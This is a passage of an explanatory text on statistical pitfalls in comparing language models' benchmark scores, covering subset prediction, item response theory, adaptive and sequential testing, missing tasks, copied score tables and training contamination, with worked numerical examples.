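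Such methods assume that the new model resembles the earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this assumption with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method had to estimate a new model's score on the full benchmark from its answers to at most 50 questions.

They divided the models into earlier and new ones in two ways. In one experiment, both groups were random samples from the same collection. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a lab releases a better model. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

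| Method | Similar new models | Better new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best-performing tinyBenchmarks version, 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected prediction, 50 random questions | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

A simple regression, fitted to earlier models' results, can predict a model's full score from its results on 50 random questions. For models similar to the earlier ones, it did better than most of the elaborate methods, which suggests that the prediction step matters more than the choice of questions. But for models better than the earlier ones, its average error was almost three times that of a plain average, probably because the weaker models' results don't show how much higher a stronger model can score.

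The corrected prediction is the only method in the study that beat a plain average of 50 questions in both experiments. It predicts the new model's result on every question from the earlier models' results, and then uses the predictions only to judge whether the random sample was unusually easy or hard:

estimate = average on tested questions + (share of questions untested) × (average prediction on untested questions − average prediction on tested questions)

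Suppose a model answers 50 questions from a 1,000-question test and gets 60% right. The predictions average 62% for those 50 questions and 58% for the other 950, so the sample seems to be four points easier than the rest of the test. The estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (58 − 62) = 56.2%. Poor predictions add little or nothing, but the estimate is still based on the tested questions. With 200 questions, the method's advantage for better models shrank to about 2%.

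Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. Their averages support this for better models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and the best alternative with 50 gave 4.0, but not for similar models, where the regression reached 2.9 points with 50 questions and a plain average of 100 gave 3.3. So prediction can be worthwhile if running a question is expensive and the new model is a minor variation on old ones.

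Later research has not settled how much careful selection helps. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports that combining a better way of choosing questions with a more flexible regression predicts scores more accurately than existing methods. The same regression also improved the results of tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points, another method that picks representative questions. Ling and colleagues compared the older methods with random subsets on 70 benchmarks and found that, with a tenth of the questions, neither had a lower average error than a random subset. On text benchmarks, the average error was 3.2 points for a random subset, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 for Anchor Points. On agent benchmarks, the errors were 5.5, 6.0 and 7.8 points, respectively.

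### An accurate score and an accurate gap

Most of these studies measure how well a method estimates one model's score. Someone comparing two models needs the difference between their scores, and a method that makes the estimate of each score more accurate can still make the estimate of the difference less accurate.

When both models in the high-overlap pair answer the same 200 random questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The gap between the scores has a standard error of only 2.1 points, because a subset that is too easy raises both scores and so has less effect on the gap. If a prediction method halves the error of each score to 1.6 points, but its errors for the two models are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. This is slightly worse than the 2.1 points from random questions, even though each score is more accurate.

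The problem is greater when one model is new and the other is among those used to build the method. The old model's score is then known or easy to predict. If the method underestimates the new model by ten points, as a regression fitted to weaker models easily could, the two models will appear tied when the new one is ten points better.

Ling and colleagues found that most random subsets estimate scores well but a few are far off, mainly because models tend to succeed on the same questions, so an easy subset raises all their scores. Their method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. With a tenth of the questions, this reduced the average error on agent benchmarks from 5.5 points to 4.8. But an error that raises every score equally cancels out when we subtract two scores, so the instability BestRand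 was designed to reduce matters much less for the gap between two models. BestRand may still help a comparison in other ways.

Yauney and colleagues tested whether small subsets of questions rank two models in the same order as the full test. They looked for the smallest score gap at which a method of choosing questions gets the order right at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method reached 80% for models 3.5 points apart. For models two points apart, the methods were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

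Ten questions picked by Anchor Points were enough to order models more than four points apart, while random subsets needed more. With 250 questions or more, random subsets did about as well as chosen ones, and with 500 they correctly ordered models two points apart over 90% of the time. Models of similar size and ability are the hardest to order, and comparing them is common. Among models with eight billion parameters, 51% of the pairwise comparisons could not be reliably preserved with 25 questions.

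With a random subset, the better model will score higher 80% of the time if the true gap is only 0.84 standard errors, but the gap must be 2.80 standard errors for the difference to be statistically significant 80% of the time. A subset that usually ranks the two models correctly may therefore be far too small to show that one is better than the other.

Ndzomga found a similar difference between scores and rankings on eight agent benchmarks. When agents ran on a harness that was not used to choose the subset, the subset predicted their scores much less accurately, but it still put about 90% of pairs in the right order with the best selection method for each benchmark. That average includes many pairs that are far apart and easy to order, so it is weak evidence that a subset can correctly order two neighbours on a leaderboard.

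Ndzomga recommends running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly every agent solves, or nearly every agent fails, seldom separate two agents. This filter cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it left about 21 of the 50 tasks and saved about $95 per agent at HAL's listed prices. The average rank correlation with the full test was 0.92, compared with 0.90 for random subsets of the same size.

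Ndzomga rejects random subsets because they are sometimes much worse, with a correlation as low as 0.70 on this benchmark. But 0.70 is the worst of several hundred random draws, and a fixed rule produces far fewer results from which to pick a worst case. Comparing averages is fairer, and the averages differ little on SWE-bench Verified Mini but a lot on some other benchmarks, such as the web-browsing test Online Mind2Web (0.92 against 0.81).

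A subset of medium-difficulty tasks exaggerates the gap between two models, because it leaves out many tasks on which they agree. It also becomes out of date as models improve. If two new models both solve every task in the subset, they tie on it, even if one also solves many of the hard tasks that the rule removed. Ndzomga therefore advises running the full benchmark after a large jump in ability, which is when comparisons usually attract the most interest.

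### Tasks that testers left out

Technical problems sometimes limit a test to a subset of the questions. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified excludes 23 of the 500 tasks for this reason. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains that all of the company's SWE-bench runs use the same 477 tasks.

We can calculate the lowest and highest scores GPT-5 could have had on all 500 tasks. It solved about 357 of the 477 it was tested on. If it had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71.4%, and if it had solved them all, about 76%. These bounds hold however hard the missing tasks are, and the gap between them is always the share of tasks left out, here 4.6 points.

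This matters when the other model attempted every task. Epoch AI explains in its notes on SWE-bench Verified that Anthropic left out 11 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but used all 500 in later releases, which would include Claude Opus 4.1. A model that scored between 71.4% and 76% on the full test could be either ahead of GPT-5 or behind it. If Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, for example, GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks to beat it. At its usual success rate, GPT-5 would have solved about 17 and led by a fraction of a percentage point. Chance alone could produce a much larger gap.

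The comparison between GPT-5 and OpenAI's older model o3 is more reliable, because both attempted the same 477 tasks. GPT-5 led by 5.8 points, or about 28 tasks. The 23 missing tasks alone could not reverse that result. Even if o3 had solved all of them and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still have led by about 0.9 points on the full test.

Worst-case bounds are usually much too pessimistic. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. When it removed the same tasks from a published result for GPT-5 Mini, the score fell only from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16, so they were not all impossible.

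Comparing both models on the tasks they have in common is better than using bounds. OpenAI published the names of all 23 missing tasks, so anyone with another model's result on each task can recalculate that model's score on the remaining 477. Seven of the 23 come from a single project, the plotting library Matplotlib, so leaving them out could favour a model that is unusually weak on that project.

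Leaving out tasks doesn't harm a comparison if the testers choose which to leave out before seeing any results, leave out the same ones for both models, and have a reason unrelated to how well either model would do. A broken download link is such a reason, but a task's need for a lot of memory may not be, since some models use more memory than others.

The greatest danger is dropping tasks after a run has failed. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and one of them crashes on ten of the tasks it did not solve. If the testers drop those ten tasks for that model alone, its score rises to 60 out of 90, or 67%, seven points above the other model's. Dropping the ten tasks for both models can still favor the one that crashed, because it failed all ten and the other may have solved some of them.

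Counting every missing result as a failure can be just as misleading. Liu examined HAL's results on an airline customer-service benchmark, where nine models each ran in two harnesses. The grading program ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way. It graded 98% of the runs in one harness but only 51% in the other, and HAL's software recorded the rest as failures. On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, the second harness scored 13 points lower. When Liu graded the missing runs by the same rule, the two harnesses tied. The same fault could create a gap between two models that end their conversations differently, so testers should report what share of each model's runs the grader scored.

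### Stopping once a winner seems clear

Testers can also save money by running the questions in batches and stopping when one model is clearly ahead. On a fixed list with one run per question, stopping early can't change the winner if the lead is larger than the number of questions left. For example, if A is 40 questions ahead and only 39 remain, B can't catch up.

Testers usually want to stop long before that, and the ordinary significance threshold is then too lenient. In the earlier example, checking after each of ten batches raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%.

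*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a group sequential test, which medical researchers use to end clinical trials early. Testers decide in advance how many times they will check the results. The paper uses Stuart Pocock's version, which applies the same threshold at every check. For ten checks, the threshold is about 2.56 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 used for a single check, to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Testers who don't want to fix the number of checks can use the running bet described earlier, which *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls an e-process.

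Arviv and colleagues tried their method on 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50 on a leaderboard for models that process images and text. When the two models' scores differed by more than two points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the work. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the full set of questions. They also let testers stop once the models are clearly within two points of each other, which saves a lot of work on pairs whose difference is too small to matter.

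They report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated only 55%. Part of this advantage came from using more questions on close pairs, where their method could continue through all 14,400. They acknowledge that a test with a single planned check has more power for the same number of questions.

Comparing two models that perform similarly may take almost the whole benchmark, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also observes in its review of 119 papers on shortened tests. The savings therefore depend on the gap in performance between the models, which testers don't know beforehand, so they should have enough money for the full test before they start.

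The order of the questions has to be random. Many tests list their questions by subject, so the first 200 might all be about algebra, and the model better at algebra would win before any writing questions were asked. If questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, each group should stay in one batch.

Stopping early also exaggerates the winner's lead, even with a valid sequential test. Suppose testers compare the low-overlap pair with a true gap of three points and plan ten checks, one after every 100 questions. At the first check, the gap has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the test stops in A's favor only if A leads by more than 13 points. In every comparison that ends there with A ahead, the measured lead is more than four times the true one. The test can support the conclusion that A is better, but testers who need to know the size of the lead should keep testing, or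 run both models on a fresh set of questions whose size they fix in advance.

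## Comparing models that answered different questions

The methods so far need both models to have answered at least some of the same questions. Examiners often compare students who have no questions in common. For example, students who take a language test in March get a different paper from those who take it in June, and universities still compare their results. This works if the examiners know how hard every question on both papers is, measured on a single scale, because they can then estimate how each student would have done on the other paper.

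### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, the method behind tinyBenchmarks, comes from educational testing. It puts each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, and the difference between them determines the chance of a right answer:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic curve. It gives a 50% chance of a correct answer when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% for much stronger test takers and 0% for much weaker ones. The number a is the question's discrimination, which sets the curve's steepness. Suppose one model's ability is 0.25 below a question's difficulty and another's is 0.25 above it. If a is 0.5, their chances are 47% and 53%. If a is 2, they are 38% and 62%, so the question separates the two models much better. The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model,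 gives every question the same discrimination. A more elaborate version adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing.

Suppose a is 1 throughout. Model A gets 80% of 200 easy questions right, all with a difficulty of −1, and model B gets 50% of 200 hard questions right, all with a difficulty of +1. Turning the formula around gives

ability = difficulty + ln(share right / share wrong)

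A's ability is −1 + ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.39, and B's is 1 + ln(0.5/0.5) = 1. B is therefore the better model, although its score is 30 points lower. The formula predicts that B would get 88% of the easy questions right and A would get 35% of the hard ones. B's lead of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.23, so it is statistically significant.

The result depends on the hard questions being two units harder than the easy ones. If they were only 1.39 units harder, the models would tie, and with any smaller difference A would be ahead.

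Testers estimate difficulties from the results of earlier models. These estimates must account for both the share of models that fail a question and how capable those models are, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains. A question that half of the strong models miss is harder than one that half of the weak models miss. Software therefore estimates abilities and difficulties together by looking for the values that make the recorded results most likely. Testers can then keep the difficulties fixed and estimate only the ability of a new model.

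### Giving each model its own test

Once the difficulties are known, testers can choose different questions for each model. A question that a model is almost sure to get right tells us little about its ability. The theory measures how much a question tells us by its information, which is

a² × (chance of a right answer) × (chance of a wrong answer)

With a = 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, and one that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly provides 0.0475. One well-matched question therefore provides about as much information as five easy ones. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

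An adaptive test starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability level. The test stops after a fixed number of questions or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to models still in training. They estimated difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested 61 to 94 saved copies of each of six other models. They also estimated abilities from randomly chosen questions, to separate the effect of the ability scale from the effect of choosing questions adaptively. In the table, rank error is the distance between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the training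 curve moved up and down relative to its overall change.

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Ability from random questions | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Ability from adaptive questions | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, choosing questions adaptively hardly improved the ranks but halved the fluctuation. The smoother curves help a developer track one model. They are weaker evidence for comparing different models, because a method that always overrates one model by the same amount would also give it a smooth curve.

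In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested finished models with ATLAS, a system they calibrated on more than 3,000 models. It needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark, up to 90% fewer than the full tests. A random sample also leaves out most of the questions, so it is a fairer baseline than the full test. On HellaSwag, ATLAS estimated a model's full score with an average error of 2.0 points from 41 questions, compared with 2.4 points from 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average error was 2.3 points from 48 ATLAS questions and 2.1 points from 100 random ones.

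ATLAS also seems to overstate its precision on some benchmarks. Its strictest version stops when the calculated standard error of its ability estimate falls to 0.1, which should give an average error of about 0.08. Its estimates differed from the full-test estimates by an average of 0.064 on TruthfulQA but 0.157 on HellaSwag.

One possible reason is that a test that picks the most discriminating questions also picks some that, by chance, looked more discriminating in earlier results than they are. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark. Statistical settings that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised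 these figures to 68% and 76%. Even then, a question that keeps 70% of its discrimination provides only about half the expected information, because information is proportional to the square of discrimination. The paper's adaptive tests still recovered the scores on several safety benchmarks from about ten questions each.

Adaptive tests also make the measured gap between two models more sensitive to errors in question difficulty. If both models answer the same question, an error in its estimated difficulty shifts both ability estimates in the same direction and largely cancels out of the gap. In ATLAS, different models' tests overlapped by only 11% to 23%, so most such errors would remain. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to graded answers and uses most of its questions on closely matched models, whose order a small error could reverse.

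### Whether language models fit the theory

*The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), a guide to comparing university courses taken by different students, lists three assumptions behind these methods. A single ability per student must be enough to explain the results. Once we know a student's ability, their result in one course must not help predict their result in another. Abilities and difficulties must stay constant over time. For language models, the groups of related questions described earlier give reason to doubt the second assumption.

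There is good evidence for a broad common ability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, for models early in training, ability estimates from different benchmarks mostly agree closely. But correlations like these come largely from differences between weak and strong models, so they do not show that one number is enough to rank two leading models.

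A single scale describes safety test results poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one common factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. If one model takes the first test and another takes the second, we cannot use a common "safety" scale to determine which is safer. Hofmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a separate scale for each benchmark, after a single scale for all six gave worse results.

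Even within one benchmark, a question may be hard for one model and easy for another of equal ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 right answers overall. But on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, one scored about 30 points higher than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points lower when it was C. An adaptive test that happened to give the two models different proportions of A and C questions would show a gap in ability that the full test does not.

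Some of the variation in question difficulty between models comes from how testers score the answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues found that questions with the same correct option grouped together more strongly when the software compared the probabilities of the option letters than when it compared the full text of the options. Better scoring could therefore make difficulties more alike across models, but it would not remove real differences in skill. Difficulty also varies with language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of only about 0.47 between the difficulties of the same questions in different languages, so difficulties measured in English are a poor guide to a test in another language.

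Wang also objects that answer noise makes the difficulty of a single question hard to estimate. If 12 models each answer a question once and each has an even chance of being right, the share of right answers has a standard error of 14 percentage points, or about 0.6 units of difficulty. With 102 models, the standard error is still 0.2 units. A question that strong models miss and weak ones solve may look faulty only because of a few unlucky answers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* reports that its estimates from 12 models were stable when any one model was left out, but this is a weak check because eleven twelfths of the data stay the same.

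Random errors in difficulty matter less in a long test because they average out. With 100 questions, an error of 0.6 units per question adds only about 0.06 to the error in the ability estimate. These errors matter more in a short adaptive test, especially one that selects questions with extreme estimates.

Madaan and colleagues made a related criticism, writing of a "false promise" because item response methods made training curves less steady. In reply, Hofmann and colleagues confirm the problem for fixed sets of questions. With 100 questions, tinyBenchmarks gave a fluctuation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for a plain random sample. But choosing questions adaptively lowered it to 6.1, so they blame the fixed sets and not item response theory. Their tests of 100 MMLU questions averaged 0.01 questions with wrong answer keys, compared with 0.75 in random samples, so the estimates must contain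 real information about individual questions.

This does not fully address Wang's point. Testers usually score MMLU from the answer probabilities, which leaves little answer noise. Agent tasks have much more answer noise, and far fewer models have been tested on them.

New models pose the biggest practical problem. If no earlier model solved a question, the data cannot show how hard it is. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such questions get the same maximum difficulty, so a model better than all the earlier ones soon reaches questions that may differ in difficulty but have the same estimate. They recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) instead generates new questions near the limit of the new model's ability and adds them to the scale.

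Li, Tang and colleagues used ARC, a set of school science questions, to test how well old estimates hold for newer models. When they calibrated ATLAS on models from before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in the predicted score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. They consider this accuracy reasonable. It is enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but 4.4 points is more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

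Defenders of the theory can reply that school tests do not meet its assumptions exactly either. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that a comparison can be valid even if the questions used to connect two tests do not keep exactly the same difficulty. This holds when the changes are small compared with the gap between the models. In the example above, B would still lead if the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions were wrong by 0.3 units, but not if it were wrong by 0.7.

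### Connecting tests through what they share

Two tests often share some questions, or some models have taken both. If models A and B answered enough of the same questions, it is simplest to compare them on those alone. If they have none in common, they can be compared through a third model that took both tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 65% |
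| Model C | 60% | 50% |

A leads C by 10 points on the first test, and B leads C by 15 on the second, so we estimate that B is five points better than A. Each lead is an ordinary paired comparison. If each has a standard error of two points, the five-point estimate has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, and is not significant. The estimate would also be wrong if C happened to be unusually good at the first test. Using many connecting models like C makes this less likely, unless they all share the same strength.

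Item response theory uses the same idea to join separately estimated scales, which can differ in their zero point and unit. Suppose the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1 on the first scale, and an average of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the second. An ability of 0.5 on the second scale is one standard deviation above the shared questions' average, so it becomes 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 on the first. ATLAS joined its scales through shared models instead of shared questions, because all its calibration models had answered every question.

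A mixed model, such as the one Mandujano Reyes uses, can handle a table with any pattern of missing answers, provided that shared questions or language models connect the table's parts. It estimates an effect for each question from whichever language models answered it, and adjusts for that effect when comparing the language models. Leaving out the question effects loses most of the benefit. In the comparison of six small models described earlier, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points with effects for subjects alone and 1.30 with effects for questions as well, almost the same as in a paired test.

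These methods assume that gaps in the table are unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly, after accounting for its ability and the questions' difficulty. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a case where this assumption fails. At its "high" reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 visual puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. Answers returned early were more often right, and weaker settings had also tended to fail the puzzles without answers. The score on all 100 puzzles could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on how many of the missing answers would have been right. A mixed model could adjust for the missing puzzles being harder, but not for o3 running out of time on puzzles it would have got wrong.

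The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and used developers' own reports for 14, mostly older ones. The index uses each model's highest score across settings, which slightly favours models tested in more settings.

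Other researchers predict the missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from models released earlier. The typical error was 9.2 points when one of the new model's scores was known, 4.8 when five were known and 2.6 when ten were known. Such predictions can help testers decide which benchmark to run next, but they are poor evidence that one model beats another on a benchmark that neither has been tested on, because they are reliable only if both models follow the pattern of older ones.

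### Tables copied from different reports

The most common comparison of this kind is a table in which a company reports its model's scores beside scores copied from its rivals' announcements. Scores listed under the same benchmark name may come from different versions, questions or setups, and readers rarely have the question-level results needed for a paired test.

Scores copied from published results can still be fairly accurate on a simple test. Epoch AI ran one model from each of eight developers on GPQA-Diamond, and none of its scores differed significantly from the published ones. The largest difference was 2.8 points. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, however, so the comparison could have missed a systematic difference of a few points, and it covered only one short test.

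In the same data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's published score was 86.4% and GPT-5's was 85.7%. The unpaired 95% interval extends about seven points to either side of that 0.7-point gap, so a reader can't tell from these scores which model is better. Grok 4's published score was 87.5% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 69.8%. That gap of 17.7 points is more than four standard errors, and Epoch AI's own runs found a gap of 20. A reader can safely conclude that Grok 4 did better, but not exactly by how much.

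Scores can differ much more between setups on longer and harder tests. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics, while most rivals scored around 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got a score closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or used a different set of problems. An earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The models also differed. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December. On ARC Prize's own puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with more, while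 the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

Chance is an implausible explanation for the gap, which would be about four standard errors if the scores were 25% of 180 problems and 10% of 290. The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on the old set means 45 solved problems. If the later 290 included all 45, a model that solved them again would score at least 15.5%, even if it failed every new problem.

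Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's result for o3-mini at high effort was 11%. Glazer did not know what produced the higher scores but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. The lower score therefore better indicated what customers would get, and it agreed with Epoch AI's later test.

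Even 10% is well above 2%, so o3 was still ahead of the earlier models. But the results don't support the claim that it solved more than ten times as many problems, because that ratio compares a special setup of an unreleased model with ordinary runs of the other models.

FrontierMath changed again in November 2025, when Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens and retested only a selection of recent ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. For its index, Epoch AI adjusts old scores by treating the faulty problems as unsolvable, which would turn 10% on the main set into about 17.5%. This adjustment is reasonable for an index that averages many benchmarks, but it is too rough to settle a close comparison between o3 and a model tested on the corrected problems. That would require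 running o3 on those problems too.

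## When the shared questions favour one model

Shared questions can favour one model for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. This is a kind of fit, as defined earlier, and pairing does not remove it from the difference between the models' scores.

In the high-overlap pair, model A got 720 of 1,000 questions right and model B got 690. Suppose A had learned the answers to 30 of those questions in training and would otherwise have missed them, as B did. Without that help, both models would have scored 69%, so the gap we want to measure is zero. The unpaired interval for A's lead, −1.0 to +7.0 points, includes zero, but the paired interval, +1.1 to +4.9, does not. Pairing has narrowed the interval around a gap that is three points too large. More questions from the same source would narrow it further without reducing that error.

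Testers cannot detect this kind of bias from any standard error. They have to measure the gap again under conditions that remove the suspected advantage.

### Unequal exposure in training

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to it because its tasks come from public software projects that many companies use for training. To pass, a model's fix to the software must satisfy hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original human fix.

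In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

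Such flaws make exposure more valuable, because a model that remembers the original fix already knows the name that other models have to guess from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so a model that solved none of them would trail by 6.2 points on these tasks alone.

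OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized about every task, over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of the material. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini produced details of one task and its fix from the task's identifier alone.

Contamination may still affect the gaps between the three models' scores. OpenAI published examples for each model but didn't count the tasks that each one remembered. Even equal exposure can help models unequally, because a remembered answer raises the score only if the model would otherwise have failed. Suppose two models have seen the same 100 of the 500 tasks. Without that exposure, the stronger would have solved 90 of them and the weaker 50. If both remember every fix, the stronger gains 10 tasks and the weaker gains 50, so the stronger model's lead shrinks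 by eight percentage points. A model might also recite a fix when asked but not use it while working on the task. OpenAI's questioning is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much of any gap comes from exposure.

When the training data are available, testers can search them for the test questions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes such a search through 6,072,160 examples from 309 training tasks. It also explains that the developers of the open model Tulu 3 excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of their test questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, an overlap just below that limit would be about 20 questions, which could still move a score by up to two points. Searches for matching text also tend to miss reworded or translated questions.

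When the training data are secret, testers can compare the models on older questions and then on questions written after both models' training cutoffs. The table shows a hypothetical result.

| | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 65% |
| Model B | 72% | 64% |
| A's lead | 8 points | 1 point |

Both scores fall, perhaps because the newer questions are harder, but greater difficulty should affect both models. The seven-point drop in A's lead suggests that A had seen more of the older questions. If each lead has a standard error of two points, the drop has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it is statistically significant. The newer questions might instead cover topics that suit B, so the drop doesn't prove contamination. The newer questions must also postdate both models' training data. If A's training data end in March and B's end in September, a question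 from June is new only to A.

### Unequal practice at the type of task

A model can gain an advantage without seeing any of the test questions if its training includes similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, treat such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons.

Developers differ in how much practice they give their models. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* reports that the developers of the Flan training data left out MMLU and removed 44 tasks related to it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes almost the opposite approach, in which researchers select training documents for their similarity to benchmark questions. They score a sample of documents by closeness to the benchmark examples, then train a classifier on those scores to rank the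 rest.

Even a few examples of a task in a model's training data may improve its performance on that task. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built from the same LLaMA model, for examples of RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. It found none in Alpaca's data and 33 in Vicuna's. Alpaca performed 3.1% better than LLaMA on the task, and Vicuna performed 10.6% better. The two models' training data differed in other ways too, so the 33 examples may explain only part of the difference.

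Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied practice on a larger scale, with 56 models. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training text. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the value of log C at which models start to beat guessing. α is how quickly scores rise beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

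They next gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead became small and was no longer significant. A non-significant gap doesn't prove equality, but a second experiment supports the same explanation. They gave copies of the older models this kind of training, and the copies gained a lead like that of the newer models. That lead vanished once all the models had more of the same training.

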